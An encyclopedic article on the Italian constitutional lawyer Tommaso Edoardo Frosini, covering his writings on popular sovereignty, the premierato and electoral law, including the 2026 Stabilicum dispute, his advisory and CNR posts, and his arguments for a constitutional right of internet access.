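# Tommaso Edoardo Frosini: career and constitutional scholarship

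## Education, first university posts and books on popular sovereignty, 1989–2007

Tommaso Edoardo Frosini (born 1964) is an Italian constitutional lawyer and full professor of comparative public law at the Università Suor Orsola Benincasa in Naples, where he has taught since 2007. He became known for his work on popular sovereignty and on how Italians choose their governments. He later turned to constitutional questions about computers, the internet and artificial intelligence.

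Scholars of comparative public law compare the constitutions, governments and public institutions of different countries. They might ask why British governments tend to last longer than Italian ones, and how much of the difference comes from written rules. Some other terms recur throughout Frosini's work. Constitutionalism is the doctrine that a constitution exists to limit power and protect individual freedom. Popular sovereignty is the principle, in Article 1 of the Italian Constitution, that supreme power belongs to the people, who exercise it within constitutional limits. A form of government is the way a constitution divides power among parliament, government and head of state, as in parliamentary or presidential systems. In Italy's parliamentary system, the president of the Republic appoints the prime minister, who then needs the confidence of parliament.

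### Training and early posts

Frosini earned a law degree at La Sapienza in Rome in 1989 and a doctorate in the theory of the state and comparative political institutions there in 1995. These dates come from the *Curriculum vitae* he signed in November 2014. In 1998 he was admitted in Rome as a lawyer entitled to plead before the higher courts.

He began teaching at Luiss, a private university in Rome, where he was an assistant in the history of modern constitutions from 1996/97 to 2000/01. In 1999/2000 he also took over the course in comparative public law at the University of Sassari, in Sardinia. He was full professor there from 2000/01 to 2006/07 and also taught constitutional law. Between 2001 and 2004 he returned to Luiss to teach a course in the doctrine of the state, the Italian name for the general theory of the state.

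Full professor (*ordinario*) is the highest rank in an Italian university, and the post is permanent. In those years, new full professors first spent three years on probation with the title *straordinario*. This is why the author's note to Frosini's 2002 book gives his title as *straordinario*, while his CV lists him as *ordinario* from 2000.

The publications listed in Frosini's CV show the origins of his first book. In 1992 he published one article on electoral reform and referendums and another on sovereignty in the work of Hermann Heller and Rudolf Smend, German jurists of the Weimar Republic (1919–1933). He also published a first short piece on computer data that year. Over the next few years he wrote about Weimar again and about direct democracy in the assembly that drafted the Italian Constitution.

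### The people inside the constitution

Frosini published *Sovranità popolare e costituzionalismo* ("Popular sovereignty and constitutionalism") in Milan in 1997. The two ideas in the title are in tension, because a people with supreme power can presumably do as it likes, while a constitution is meant to limit whoever holds power. He later gave a brief answer to this problem in English in *In Praise of Sovereignty* (2013), which refers to the 1997 book for the connection between the two ideas.

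Frosini approaches the problem of sovereignty through a debate of the 1920s. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1920 that only the legal order as a whole is sovereign, so no person or body can be. Carl Schmitt, in Germany, answered in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the state of exception, the emergency in which normal law stops. Frosini reads Schmitt's definition alongside Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees and whose abuse undermined German democracy. But the same constitution declared that sovereignty comes from the people. The democratic constitutions written after the Second World War adopted that idea, and in his view they leave no room for a single decider, whether a leader or a people imagined as having a single will.

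For Frosini, the people of Article 1 are a multitude of individuals, groups and small communities. They remain a multitude after an election has produced a majority, so no majority can claim to be the people. He also treats popular sovereignty as one principle within the constitution, alongside the inviolability of fundamental rights, and gives up the older view of the people as the constitution's author. He draws on the jurist Carlo Esposito, who held that outside the constitution there was only arbitrary popular will, not sovereignty. Frosini also widens the exercise of sovereignty beyond voting to include the use of constitutional rights, which continues between elections.

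On this account, rights are part of the content of popular sovereignty, not external limits on it. This is an attractive solution, but if speaking, associating or taking part in local affairs already counts as exercising sovereignty, the word covers almost everything a free citizen does and is little help in deciding who should govern. Frosini tries to draw a practical consequence in his work on forms of government.

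### The electorate as the missing player

In the preface to *Forme di governo e partecipazione popolare* (2002), an essay collection whose third, enlarged edition appeared in 2008, Frosini names the electorate, parliament and the government itself as the active players in any form of government. He writes that the electorate never had the chance to fill this role in postwar Italy, where people voted for parties, which then settled among themselves who would govern.

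The Spanish constitutional lawyer Ignacio Torres Muro published a long, sympathetic review of the book, *Las inexploradas consecuencias del principio de soberanía popular* (2003). He notes that its opening essay reworks the fifth chapter of the 1997 book, which he considers the most ambitious thing Frosini had published by then. In that essay Frosini proposes a new way to classify forms of government. Scholars traditionally classify them by how separate the legislature and executive are and which one dominates. Frosini classifies them by the voters' role in choosing each. A government has "direct legitimation" if voters choose it, in law or in practice, as well as their representatives, and "indirect legitimation" if they choose only their representatives. This puts parliamentary Britain and semi-presidential France, which textbooks classify separately, in the same category.

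Frosini goes further and holds that popular sovereignty in a liberal democracy requires democracy of the direct kind. This does not follow from his account of the people as a multitude, because someone could accept that account and conclude that a parliament elected by proportional representation reflects such a people best. Italian constitutional lawyers had already argued over this. Torres Muro reports that Carlo Lavagna maintained that the Constitution presupposed proportional representation, while Giuseppe Maranini attacked the excesses of party rule. Frosini, who had written the introduction to a volume of Maranini's in 1996, is closer to Maranini.

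### Majorities, referendums and electoral systems

Frosini objects that proportional representation moves power from citizens to parties. He argues that an electoral law should provide a sound majority and an effective minority, and need not reproduce every shade of opinion in parliament. He therefore has some sympathy for a 1953 law that most Italians remember as the "swindle law" (*legge truffa*), which promised extra seats to any alliance that won more than half the votes. No alliance won a majority, and parliament repealed the law.

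Frosini is much more pleased with the electoral reforms of the 1990s, in which he says referendums played a large part. He argues that by voting directly on electoral rules, Italians rediscovered the majority principle through an act of popular sovereignty. But he warns that a referendum initiated by a single actor inevitably becomes plebiscitary, because voters approve or reject whoever called it and the question on the ballot matters less. Torres Muro singles out this warning as especially acute.

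Frosini uses "majority principle" to mean either a rule for electing, under which the candidate with the most votes takes the seat, or a rule for governing, under which the winning side carries out its programme and answers for it. Germany is his example of a country that has only the rule for governing. Its electoral system is proportional, with a 5 per cent threshold, but the parties form two camps and each presents a candidate for chancellor. The example is good, but it weakens his case against proportional voting because it suggests that the shape of the party system matters at least as much as the electoral system.

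The second half of the 2002 book covers more practical questions, including the direct election of mayors, which a 1993 law had introduced. The election goes to a second round if necessary, and bonus seats give the winner a majority on the council. Frosini approves of this system and defends the limit of two consecutive terms as a guard against personal power. The regions later adopted directly elected presidents, with a rule that a vote of no confidence in the president automatically brings new elections for both president and assembly. On another regional question, Frosini criticised the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, for leaving votes for lists under a 3 per cent threshold out of the count. He objected that the court had preferred the supposed spirit of the law to its express words.

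Frosini thought the reforms were incomplete, and he called the national shift of the late 1990s a change without transformation. Although he wanted stronger governments, he warned that favouring executives for too long could bring back oligarchic and technocratic power.

Also in 2002, Laterza published *Le votazioni*, his book on voting. His short reference entry *Sistemi elettorali* shows his approach to the subject. He begins with the usual definition of an electoral system as a mechanism that turns votes into seats, which he finds cold. He adds that electoral systems also organise how a people exercises its sovereignty and influence the form of government.

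### The case for a stronger prime minister

*Premierato* is the Italian name for a parliamentary system with a strengthened prime minister, who in some versions is directly elected. In 2004 Frosini edited a volume on it, *Il Premierato nei governi parlamentari*, and contributed the chapter *Premierato e sistema parlamentare*. He complains in the chapter that Italian politicians had been using one word for several incompatible schemes. In his own provisional definition, the prime minister is "indicated (not elected!)" by the voters, together with the majority that he leads. The prime minister then needs the confidence of both the electorate and parliament on the same programme.

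He hopes for a government that lasts the whole parliamentary term and then answers for its record. Voters would know beforehand who would govern and with what programme, and could remove a government that had done badly. He calls this a new form of freedom and derives it from popular sovereignty.

Britain is his model, with the proviso that nobody can copy it. The British system rests on habits and on disciplined parties more than on rules, and to reproduce it elsewhere, he remarks, one would have to move the British there too. Even in Britain the voters' choice is not final: by Frosini's count, 5 of the 12 prime ministers of the previous half-century had entered office by succession within their party, as John Major did after Margaret Thatcher in 1990. Italy would have to write down what the British leave to convention. He proposed, among other things, that:

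- the president of the Republic appoint the prime minister on the basis of the election result;
- the winning majority be free to replace the prime minister during the term, but not to exchange itself for a different majority;
- the prime minister be able to dismiss ministers and to obtain an early dissolution of parliament;
- the opposition have a constitutional status, with the power to challenge laws directly before the Constitutional Court.

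The centre-right government had put its own bill before parliament. Frosini liked much of it but objected that a lost confidence vote would dissolve the Chamber of Deputies automatically. He would have given the defeated prime minister a few days to choose between resigning and calling an election.

He took the subject to a wider public on 29 September 2004, in the newspaper *La Voce Repubblicana*. *C'era una volta il federalismo. Che piaceva a tutti, poi…* (2004) tells three stories in the style of a fairy tale. The first is about federalism, which everyone liked until the constitutional reform of 2001 gave the state and the regions so many shared powers that the Constitutional Court had to deal with a great many disputes. The second is about devolution, the plan to hand health, schools and local police to the regions. The third is about the *premierato*, which was popular until some of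 its supporters began to warn of dictatorship. Frosini wanted the Constitution to link the election result to the prime minister because, after Romano Prodi fell, Massimo D'Alema and Giuliano Amato had governed in turn without a new vote, which he regards as a betrayal of the electorate. He welcomes the amendments that had softened the bill, takes the opposition's abstention in a first vote as a good sign, and asks for reason and dialogue.

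The article is clear and good-humoured, but its author was involved in the reform. Almost twenty years later, he recalled sitting on the committee that prepared it in 2002–2003. His hopes for agreement also seem optimistic. In *La forma di governo nel progetto di riforma costituzionale*, the constitutional lawyer Marco Olivetti closely ties the reforms of those years to the programme of the coalition that took office after the 2001 election. The Chamber passed the bill on 15 October 2004, and voters eventually rejected the reform in a referendum.

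### The objection from personal power

The main objection to Frosini's view was that a prime minister who could claim a personal mandate and dissolve a parliament that resisted him might come to treat elections as plebiscites and parliament as an obstacle. The warnings of dictatorship that Frosini dismisses in the newspaper were a popular version of this objection. In the notes to his chapter, he lists the jurists Gianni Ferrara and Lorenza Carlassare among the severe critics of the government's bill.

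Frosini replies with an argument from the German political scientist Ernst Fraenkel, who in 1958 described every democratic constitutional state as a mixture of representative and plebiscitary elements. Citizens want someone to represent them, and they also want a say in who governs. Frosini thinks the plebiscitary element is no cause for alarm so long as it is combined with representation within a liberal constitution. But he accepts that stronger governing institutions call for stronger safeguards, above all an organised opposition able to watch the government closely. His reply would therefore not answer the objection if a reform gave the prime minister new powers without strengthening the opposition.

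In *Premierato forte e premierato elettivo* (2003), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori made a narrower criticism, of the direct election of the prime minister. Only Israel had tried it, with unsatisfactory results. This criticism hardly applied to Frosini's 2004 proposal, in which the prime minister was to be indicated and not elected. It does apply to *Sulla forma di governo del premierato (elettivo)* (2023), in which he proposes to write direct election into the Constitution. He says he had already argued for this several times and cites the books of 1997, 2004 and 2008, although his chapter in the 2004 volume expressly excludes it.

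Frosini argues that Israel is a poor comparison for Italy because of its religious and social divisions, and that an elected prime minister there could hardly count on a coherent majority because parliament was elected by pure proportional representation. To those who object that no democracy uses the system today, he replies that French semi-presidentialism was also unprecedented in 1958. He also insists that the president of the Republic would lose nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to give the prime minister the power of early dissolution. His point about Israel's electoral law is the most persuasive, but it means that direct election works only alongside a law that all but guarantees the winner a parliamentary majority. Critics of personal power fear exactly that combination of a directly elected leader and a guaranteed majority.

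## Naples chair, public offices and legal journals

Frosini left Sassari in 2007 for Suor Orsola Benincasa, a private university, where he took the chairs of comparative public law and constitutional law and still teaches both subjects. An October 2026 interview in *Secolo d'Italia*, *Lo Stabilicum non è incostituzionale. In questo dibattito c'è molta ipocrisia*, introduces him as a full professor. According to Zazoom, a news aggregator that reposted the interview's opening, he also writes a column for the Naples daily *Il Mattino*.

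### Adviser to governments and parliament

By the time he moved to Naples, Frosini had been advising ministries for eight years. Frosini lists these appointments in his CV:

| Years | Body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Ministry for Institutional Reforms (as consultant) | Individual studies |
| 2000–2001 | Study commission on legislative drafting | A guide to writing legal texts |
| From 2002 | Study committee on bicameralism and parliamentary immunity | Reform of the two-chamber parliament and of its members' immunity |
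| 2005 | Commission at the Ministry of the Environment | Consolidated environmental laws |
| 2005–2006 | Study committee on the reform of Part Two of the Constitution | A report on what the reform would mean for the public administration |
| 2006–2009 | Commission on strikes in essential public services | Oversight of the right to strike |
| 2013 | Drafting committee at the prime minister's office | The final report on constitutional reform |

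He worked for centre-left governments, then centre-right ones, and in 2013 for Enrico Letta's broad coalition. His first consultancy was under the D'Alema and Amato governments, which he later criticised.

Most of these bodies could only advise, but the strike commission is an independent authority with powers of its own. Italian law allows workers in services such as hospitals and public transport to strike as long as a minimum service continues, and the commission supervises how they use that right. The President of the Republic appointed Frosini on the decision of the presidents of the two chambers. Frosini drew on the experience when he co-edited a book on the right to strike in 2010 and spoke to two Senate committees about strike regulation in 2011.

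The 2013 committee met from June to September and drafted a text on constitutional reform for the government to put to parliament. In May 2014, a Senate committee invited Frosini to a hearing on another attempt to change the two-chamber system.

Parliamentary committees invited Frosini to at least thirteen hearings between 2001 and 2014. The subjects included term limits for mayors, gender balance in elected office, citizenship, the abolition of the provinces, electoral law and conflicts of interest. A 2009 hearing concerned municipalities that wanted to leave Marche for Emilia-Romagna.

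As a lawyer, Frosini defended the Senate several times before the Constitutional Court in disputes between state powers (*conflitti di attribuzione*), in which one institution accuses another of intruding on its authority. Typically, a court seeks to try a senator for something he has said and the Senate claims he is immune. From 2006 he also sat on the Senate's own appeals body and arbitrated sports disputes for the Italian Olympic Committee.

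### Vice-president of the CNR

Frosini was on the board of the Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche (CNR, the National Research Council), Italy's largest public research body, by January 2017. By June 2018 he was its vice-president, a board member whom the board elects to stand in when the president is absent. His term had ended by early 2021, when, as Research Professional News reported, the board elected the sociologist Lucio d'Alessandro, the rector of Frosini's university.

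In January 2017 the CNR's president, the physicist Massimo Inguscio, asked three board members to help him supervise the organisation by each studying the problems of a group of institutes and proposing solutions. Frosini's group covered the humanities, the social sciences and cultural heritage. Morra, Bertorotta and colleagues (2017), in *Resoconto stenografico della seduta n. 790 del 22/03/2017*, questioned this arrangement in the Senate. The thirteen senators argued that the CNR's statute let the board delegate powers to the president but did not provide for the president to delegate his own to board members. They did not accuse Frosini of anything; their main complaint was that Inguscio had held other posts while president. They asked the ministers of research and finance whether the government should put the CNR under a commissioner.

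Frosini gave the short speech *Sapere giuridico come ricerca scientifica* ("Legal knowledge as scientific research") as vice-president on 1 June 2018, at a conference for the fifteenth anniversary of the online journal *Federalismi.it*. He recalled that the CNR once had a committee for legal science and paid for research projects, scholarships, books and journals. He said it had since come to promote research more than fund it, and its new leadership had inevitably favoured the hard sciences. He added that the latest national call for research projects had rewarded very few in the social sciences.

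He answered that the disciplines should mix. Physicists, doctors and computer scientists should talk to lawyers, as already happens in biolaw and legal informatics, and lawyers should leave their ivory tower. He was frank about the direction of the institution he represented. But his argument shows only that lawyers are useful to scientists, while his title makes the stronger claim that legal scholarship is itself scientific research.

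### Journals and books

In 2014 Frosini was co-director of two journals, *Percorsi costituzionali*, on constitutional law, and *Munus*, on the law of public services. He was also deputy director of *Diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo*, on comparative and European public law. By 2018 he was president of the scholarly association of the same name, and he had been on the management board of *Federalismi.it* since it was founded. He was still co-director of *Percorsi costituzionali* in the 2020s, according to Ferraro's *Curriculum vitae et studiorum*, which runs to 2024 and lists Giuseppe de Vergottini as the journal's director.

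He often published in the journals he helped to run. *Percorsi costituzionali* published his essays on the *premierato*, electoral law and lobbying, and in 2010 an article he wrote with de Vergottini on the "myth" of a political Constitutional Court.

His first general book was a constitutional law textbook, *Corso di diritto costituzionale* (2007), written with Giampiero Di Plinio and Giampaolo Parodi. *Teoremi e problemi di diritto costituzionale* ("Theorems and problems of constitutional law") followed in 2008. It includes his study of Giorgio Arcoleo, a constitutional lawyer who sat in parliament, first published as the introduction to a volume of Arcoleo's speeches. His short book in English on Italian fiscal federalism was published in Ottawa in 2010.

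*La lotta per i diritti. Le ragioni del costituzionalismo* ("The struggle for rights: the case for constitutionalism") appeared in Naples in 2011. One of its themes is the contrast between the American tradition of constitutionalism, which rests mainly on individual liberties and on institutions that voters choose directly, and the French tradition, which rests mainly on equality and representation. Frosini returned to this contrast two years later in a paper on Bruno Leoni.

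His edited volumes cover a wider range of subjects, including assisted reproduction, islands, professional football and the spread of presidential government. He also edited a collection of constitutions, including those of Belgium, the United States and Weimar Germany.

### Bruno Leoni and the limits of legislation

Bruno Leoni (1913–1967) was an Italian legal philosopher best known for *Freedom and the Law* (1961), which grew out of seminars he gave in California in 1958 alongside the economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich von Hayek. *Il costituzionalismo di Bruno Leoni* (2013) began as a talk Frosini gave for the centenary of Leoni's birth, and it is one of the clearest statements of Frosini's own liberalism. In it, he argues that liberalism and constitutionalism are the same thing, because a constitution is a technique for protecting individual liberty.

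Leoni thought that the main threat to liberty in modern democracies came from legislation. Each new statute puts some part of a person's daily life under the will of others and often displaces customs and agreements that people had worked out themselves. There are also too many statutes for anyone to know them all, yet courts apply them to everyone. Elections do not solve this problem. Leoni held that democracy conflicts with freedom when a majority decides something that individuals could have decided for themselves. He wanted to reduce the number of matters on which anyone needs to be represented.

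Frosini agrees with most of this. He accepts that legislation is necessary, but he wants it to settle general questions and not regulate the details of behaviour. He proposes a "spring cleaning" of obsolete laws and expiry dates for new ones. He thinks Italy should give more room to custom, convention and judges' decisions, as common-law countries do. He later used the same ideas to argue against detailed digital regulation. He also cites studies finding that common-law systems protect investors better, and writes that property rights matter even more than human rights for the rule of law in the economy.

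Frosini disagrees with Leoni about elections. Leoni favoured proportional representation and warned in 1966 that, in a society as divided as Italy's, a majoritarian system could destroy the smaller parties and eventually parliamentary democracy. He also doubted that letting voters choose the government would make crises less frequent. Frosini attributes these reservations to the caution of the period. He cites the American historian Charles McIlwain in response, who held that constitutionalism requires both legal limits on arbitrary power and a government fully answerable to the people.

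I think this is the weakest part of the paper. A government that must face an election in five years can still pass many laws before then, and a secure majority makes this easier. Leoni's concern for organised minorities is also consistent with Frosini's own description of the people as a multitude.

### Liberals in the Constituent Assembly

Frosini took a more conciliatory view of the two traditions in *La cultura liberaldemocratica alla Costituente* (2017), a lecture he had given at the Chamber of Deputies in October 2016. It deals with the assembly that wrote the Italian Constitution in 1946–47, and with the puzzle of why its liberal members had little influence as a group. They included the philosopher Benedetto Croce and the economist Luigi Einaudi, and their list had won 6.8 per cent of the vote and 41 seats, making them the fourth-largest group.

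Part of the explanation is that the liberals were individualists who disliked parties, just when mass parties were taking over politics. They made fine speeches but did not coordinate, and they discussed principles more readily than they drafted articles. Frosini adds what he calls the constitutional paradox of the liberals. After fascism, any democratic constitution was bound to include the separation of powers, guaranteed liberties and judicial review, so these principles were already settled when the liberals arrived.

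The metaphor is neat, but it makes the liberals' influence hard to test. If every liberal feature of the Constitution counts as inherited from them, it no longer matters who argued for it or wrote it. Frosini is more convincing on the result, a constitution that combined individual freedoms with equality and social rights. He quotes Croce's view that liberalism languishes without democracy, while democracy without liberal methods opens the way to dictatorship. In the Leoni paper he presented the American and French paths as opposites, but here he praises the Italian Constitution for bringing them together.

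The lecture also gave Frosini a liberal precedent for his views on elections. Einaudi opposed proportional representation because he thought nobody could govern with it, and favoured the British system of single-member seats. Frosini said most of the liberals wanted safeguards for stable government. With a constitutional referendum weeks away, he declined to apply any of this to current politics.

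### The electoral law of 2026

He returned to the subject in Rome on 26 March 2026, when he, Antonio Pileggi and Alessandro Sterpa gave the first lesson of that year's School of Liberalism, a course of nineteen meetings, according to L'Opinione's *Scuola di Liberalismo Enrico Morbelli #1* (2026). The lesson was titled "The Liberals and the Constitution".

By the summer he was involved in a political dispute over a new electoral law proposed by Giorgia Meloni's government. Its supporters nicknamed it the *Stabilicum*, for the stability it was meant to bring, and its opponents called it the *Melonellum*. It gives extra seats to a winning coalition and requires coalitions to name their leader in advance. While the bill was still before parliament, about 150 lawyers began to prepare challenges for the Constitutional Court. Frosini attacked them in *Il Mattino* on 20 August, calling them a "platoon",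 and tried to rebut the arguments he expected them to use.

Carlo Sorgi, a former magistrate, answered the next day in a blog post for Il Fatto Quotidiano, *Legge elettorale, il professor Frosini contro il 'plotone' dei 150 avvocati* (2026). Sorgi remarked on Frosini's "extraordinary ardour". He considered the majority bonus, the naming of a leader and preference votes, which let voters choose among a party's candidates, to be unresolved problems. Preference votes had already caused great tension in the Chamber.

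The Chamber gave the law final approval on 8 October, by 227 votes to 164. In the interview published the following morning, Frosini told Secolo d'Italia, a right-wing Italian newspaper, that neither the bonus, the naming of a prime minister, nor the rules on gender balance violated the Constitution. He complained of "much hypocrisy" in the debate and of people who use the word "unconstitutional" too casually.

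He has a good case on the bonus. In 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down a majority bonus that required no minimum share of the vote, and in 2017 it accepted one with a threshold of 40 per cent. In the new law, Parliament raised the threshold to 42 per cent. The former Chamber president Gianfranco Fini relied on that change in Il Tempo's *Legge elettorale, la scommessa di Fini* (2026) when he said he expected no constitutional objection to the bonus. But the size of the bonus also matters, because even a coalition above the threshold can receive too many extra seats.

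Naming a leader is more difficult, because Article 92 of the Constitution leaves the appointment of the prime minister to the president. Giustizia Insieme's *Legge elettorale Torniamo alla Costituzione*, written before the final vote, collects the critics' arguments. The jurist Maria Agostina Cabiddu argues that the reform reduces the president's power in practice and creates a *premierato* by ordinary law. Federico Fornaro accuses the majority of introducing indirectly what it could not achieve directly. The constitutional lawyer Andrea Pertici argues that the law changes the form of government by stealth.

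A defender of the law can answer that it leaves the text of Article 92 unchanged, and that a 2005 electoral law already had parties name a leader while expressly preserving the president's powers. This argument would suit Frosini, who had previously put the letter of an electoral law above its spirit. But in 2004, and again in 2023, he wanted to amend the Constitution to tie the prime minister to the election result. If an ordinary law can achieve much the same thing, it is not obvious why he thought an amendment necessary. The answer depends on how free a president would feel to appoint someone other than the winning coalition's named leader.

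Many people besides the original lawyers soon joined the challenges. An article hostile to them, Il Tempo's *Da Laurito a Guerritore, il “circo” della sinistra per affossare lo Stabilicum* (2026), counted 30 appeals and more than 300 signatories, including Romano Prodi and D'Alema. It cited Amato among those who thought the law could work, so the two prime ministers whom Frosini had once criticised together were now on opposite sides.

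In Naples on 26 October, the jurists Alberto Lucarelli and Massimo Villone were among those who presented the appeals against the new national electoral law at a press conference, recorded in Radio Radicale's *Conferenza stampa per illustrare i ricorsi contro la nuova legge elettorale nazionale* (2026). Ugo De Siervo, a former president of the Constitutional Court, signed the appeal in Florence. He called the law an attack on the Constitution, according to Zazoom's *Legge elettorale Ugo De Siervo firma il ricorso a Firenze* (2026).

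Some of the law's supporters were less confident than Frosini. In late November, Senate president Ignazio La Russa said he expected the Court to make some adjustments, as Zazoom's *La Russa avvisa la Consulta* (2026) reported. He insisted only that it leave the naming of the coalition leader alone.

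## From computer freedom to a right of internet access, 1992–2018

Frosini dedicated *Liberté Egalité Internet*, his book on the internet and constitutional rights, to his father, the legal philosopher Vittorio Frosini. Edoardo Raffiotta (2016), who notes the dedication in his review of the book, regards the son's research as a continuation of the father's.

### Vittorio Frosini and computer freedom

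Vittorio Frosini was born in Catania in 1922 and took degrees in philosophy in 1943 and law in 1947, according to *Notizia biografica di Vittorio Frosini*. Raffiotta calls him the first person in Italy to work on legal informatics, the study of computers and law, and dates his interest in the field to 1965. In 1968 he published *Cibernetica diritto e società* ("Cybernetics, law and society"), in which he called the computer *simia hominis*, an ape of man.

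His doctrine of computer freedom (*libertà informatica*) dates from 1981. The older idea of privacy was a right to be let alone, aimed mainly at newspapers that printed personal matters. Electronic databases raised a different problem. Even when a hospital or bank holds someone's data lawfully, and the person handed them over willingly, that person can still suffer if the data are wrong or reach someone else.

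Vittorio Frosini therefore divided computer freedom in two, following Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. The negative part is the right to keep certain personal information out of the public domain. The positive part is the right to control data already in a computer system, by finding out what they are and correcting, removing or adding to them. Lawyers also call this positive right *habeas data*, by analogy with habeas corpus. Brazil's constitution, for example, lets people go to court to see and correct what government databases hold about them.

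In 2000 he extended the doctrine of computer freedom to the internet, so that it also included the freedom to use computers to give and obtain information of every kind. He described a virtual society in which each participant is "sovereign in his decisions".

The extension made the doctrine more useful but less coherent. One person's freedom to publish information can conflict with another's right to control it. Both can invoke computer freedom, and the doctrine does not establish which claim should prevail.

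### The son's first steps

Tommaso Edoardo Frosini's short 1992 piece on computer data was a note on a privacy bill. Italy passed its first general data protection law four years later. In 2000 he wrote about Spain's new law on personal data in *Il diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica*, which had published his father's internet essay earlier that year. His CV lists a short 2003 article whose title refers to every individual's "sovereignty in decisions", an echo of his father's phrase.

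Frosini's first substantial essay on technology was *Tecnologie e libertà costituzionali* ("Technologies and constitutional freedoms"). It was published in 2003, though a footnote in his *L'ordine giuridico del digitale* (2023) dates it to 2000. His CV and an earlier footnote of his both place it in the journal's third issue of 2003, and the earlier footnote gives pages 487–504. Alessandro Morelli's *Il giudice robot e il legislatore naïf* cites another author's article that begins on page 465 of the 2003 volume, which is consistent with those page numbers. A Spanish translation of Frosini's essay appeared in 2004.

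He restated its main ideas in a chapter for *Il diritto di accesso ad Internet* (2011), a collection edited by Marina Pietrangelo of the CNR. He believes that technology has, on the whole, enlarged human freedom. He accepts that it can serve a despot as well as an enlightened ruler, but thinks a liberal state should use it to increase individual liberty. He argues that the resulting new rights are already implicit in the constitution and that interpreters have to draw them out. He later called this method technologically oriented interpretation.

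In 2006 Alessandro Pace and Michela Manetti criticised the 2003 essay in their commentary on Article 21 of the Italian Constitution, which protects freedom of expression. Frosini reports that their criticism was polite but clear, and that it concerned his tone and terms. He reuses the same language in 2011 without stating or answering their objection. In 2023 he mentions the criticism again, this time naming only Pace, and again does not reply.

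In 2008 he published a short defence of computer freedom, arguing that the theory was still relevant. He also supports his father's field, legal informatics, as one of three judges of the Vittorio Frosini prize for doctoral theses in the subject. The Fondazione Piero Calamandrei (2023), whose board he was on in 2014, awards the prize.

### The argument for a right of access

The 2011 chapter contains Frosini's best-known argument about the internet, that the constitution protects a person's ability to go online. It has four steps:

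1. People now exercise freedom of expression largely online.
2. Nobody can do this without access to the internet.
3. A constitution that protects expression therefore protects access.
4. The state must provide the services that make access real for everyone.

Frosini supports the first step by contrasting the internet with older media. Italian lawyers had come to associate free expression mainly with newspapers, radio and television, and much of the case law on Article 21 dealt with broadcasting. Most people could reach the public only through someone else's newspaper or channel. With a website, anyone can be their own printer, editor and publisher, so expression becomes an individual freedom again.

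The second step is hard to dispute. Frosini's editorial *Liberté, egalité, internet* (2014) adds that access is more than a tool, because online expression cannot exist without it. The third step follows if protection means that the state must not cut people off or block what they read.

In the fourth step, Frosini goes much further and calls access a social right, a claim to public services like those to education, health care and social security. He wants the state to pay for it through investment and social and educational policy, a notable demand from a liberal who had argued for less legislation. But the state does not have to supply equipment just because people need it to exercise a freedom. Freedom of the press, for example, never obliged governments to give everyone a printing press.

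Frosini's second argument addresses this problem better. Citizens increasingly deal with public offices online, and Italy's 2005 code on digital administration gave them rights to make payments and communicate with those offices electronically. Anyone without a connection loses part of their citizenship. Article 3 of the Constitution requires the Republic to remove economic and social obstacles that limit equality in practice, and the 2004 Stanca law on access for disabled people expressly relied on that article. On this view, the duty to provide access comes from equality and becomes stronger as the state moves its services online.

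In the 2014 editorial, Frosini cited figures showing that 34 per cent of Italians had never used the internet and that only 21 per cent had used digital public services, against a European average of 41 per cent. By the time of his 2023 article, the share who had never been online had fallen to 19 per cent, but 46 per cent lacked basic digital skills. An internet connection alone would not help them much, so a right of access that served equality would have to include teaching those skills.

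### What the courts decided

Frosini relies mainly on two decisions, one American and one French. He finds it significant that they come from the two countries where constitutionalism began, and that both courts applied eighteenth-century texts to the internet.

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the United States Supreme Court struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law against indecent material online, for violating the First Amendment. The Court said that the interest in free expression outweighed any unproven benefit of censorship. In Frosini's view, the decision extends the First Amendment to electronic speech, press and assembly, and so guarantees computer freedom.

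The decision supports his first step well but not the fourth, because the Court was telling the government to leave internet users alone. Paolo Passaglia, in *Internet nella Costituzione italiana*, reads the decision more cautiously, as mostly a technical description of a new medium that people could reach from many different sources, with only hints about what the internet might mean for personal development.

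In decision 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law against illegal file-sharing, known as Hadopi after the authority it created. The law allowed this authority to cut off a person's internet connection without a court order. Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen protects the free communication of thoughts and opinions. The Council held that this freedom now implied freedom to access online communication services, because these had become so widespread and so important to democratic life. The Council therefore ruled that an administrative authority could not have the power to disconnect people.

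This confirms the second and third steps almost word for word. But the Council was again protecting people who already had a connection, and it did not order the state to connect anyone. In 2011 Frosini conceded that the Council had not treated access as a fundamental right in itself. He dropped this qualification in 2023, when he wrote that both courts recognised and affirmed a right of access.

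Courts can also protect internet connections without recognizing a right of access. Passaglia cites a 2010 Australian case in which the Federal Court found that the file-sharing software people had used, and not their internet connection, was the means of copyright infringement.

A July 2010 decision by the Constitutional Chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court, which Frosini treats more briefly, is a better authority for the fourth step. The Chamber held that public authorities must promote and guarantee universal access to new information technologies. It found that delays in opening the telecommunications market had harmed several rights, including a right of internet access. But it cited the French decision as having declared access a basic right, and by Frosini's own account the French judges did not go that far.

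The Italian Constitutional Court was more reserved. In judgment 307 of 2004, it considered a programme that helped young people buy computers. Government lawyers asked it to recognise access to computers as a social right. The Court upheld the spending because it promoted culture, but said nothing about the right. Frosini cites the judgment in support of his position, but it only allows the state to pay for access and does not require it to. In her introduction to the 2011 collection, Pietrangelo contrasts the Court's timidity with the boldness of courts abroad.

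### Whether to amend the Constitution

In November 2010, at the Internet Governance Forum in Rome, the jurist Stefano Rodotà proposed a new Article 21-bis. It would give everyone an equal right to access the internet by "technologically adequate" means that remove economic and social obstacles.

Frosini objected because he was reluctant to amend the first part of the Constitution, which sets out rights and duties, and because he thought judges would struggle to test laws against the phrase "technologically adequate". Finland, his own example, illustrates the difficulty. A Finnish law that took effect in July 2010 made internet access a legal right and required providers to offer every home at least one megabit per second. Less than four years later, Frosini was complaining that Italy's average speed was only 4.9 megabits per second. Parliament can easily update a figure in an ordinary law,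 but judges would have to keep reinterpreting a fixed constitutional phrase.

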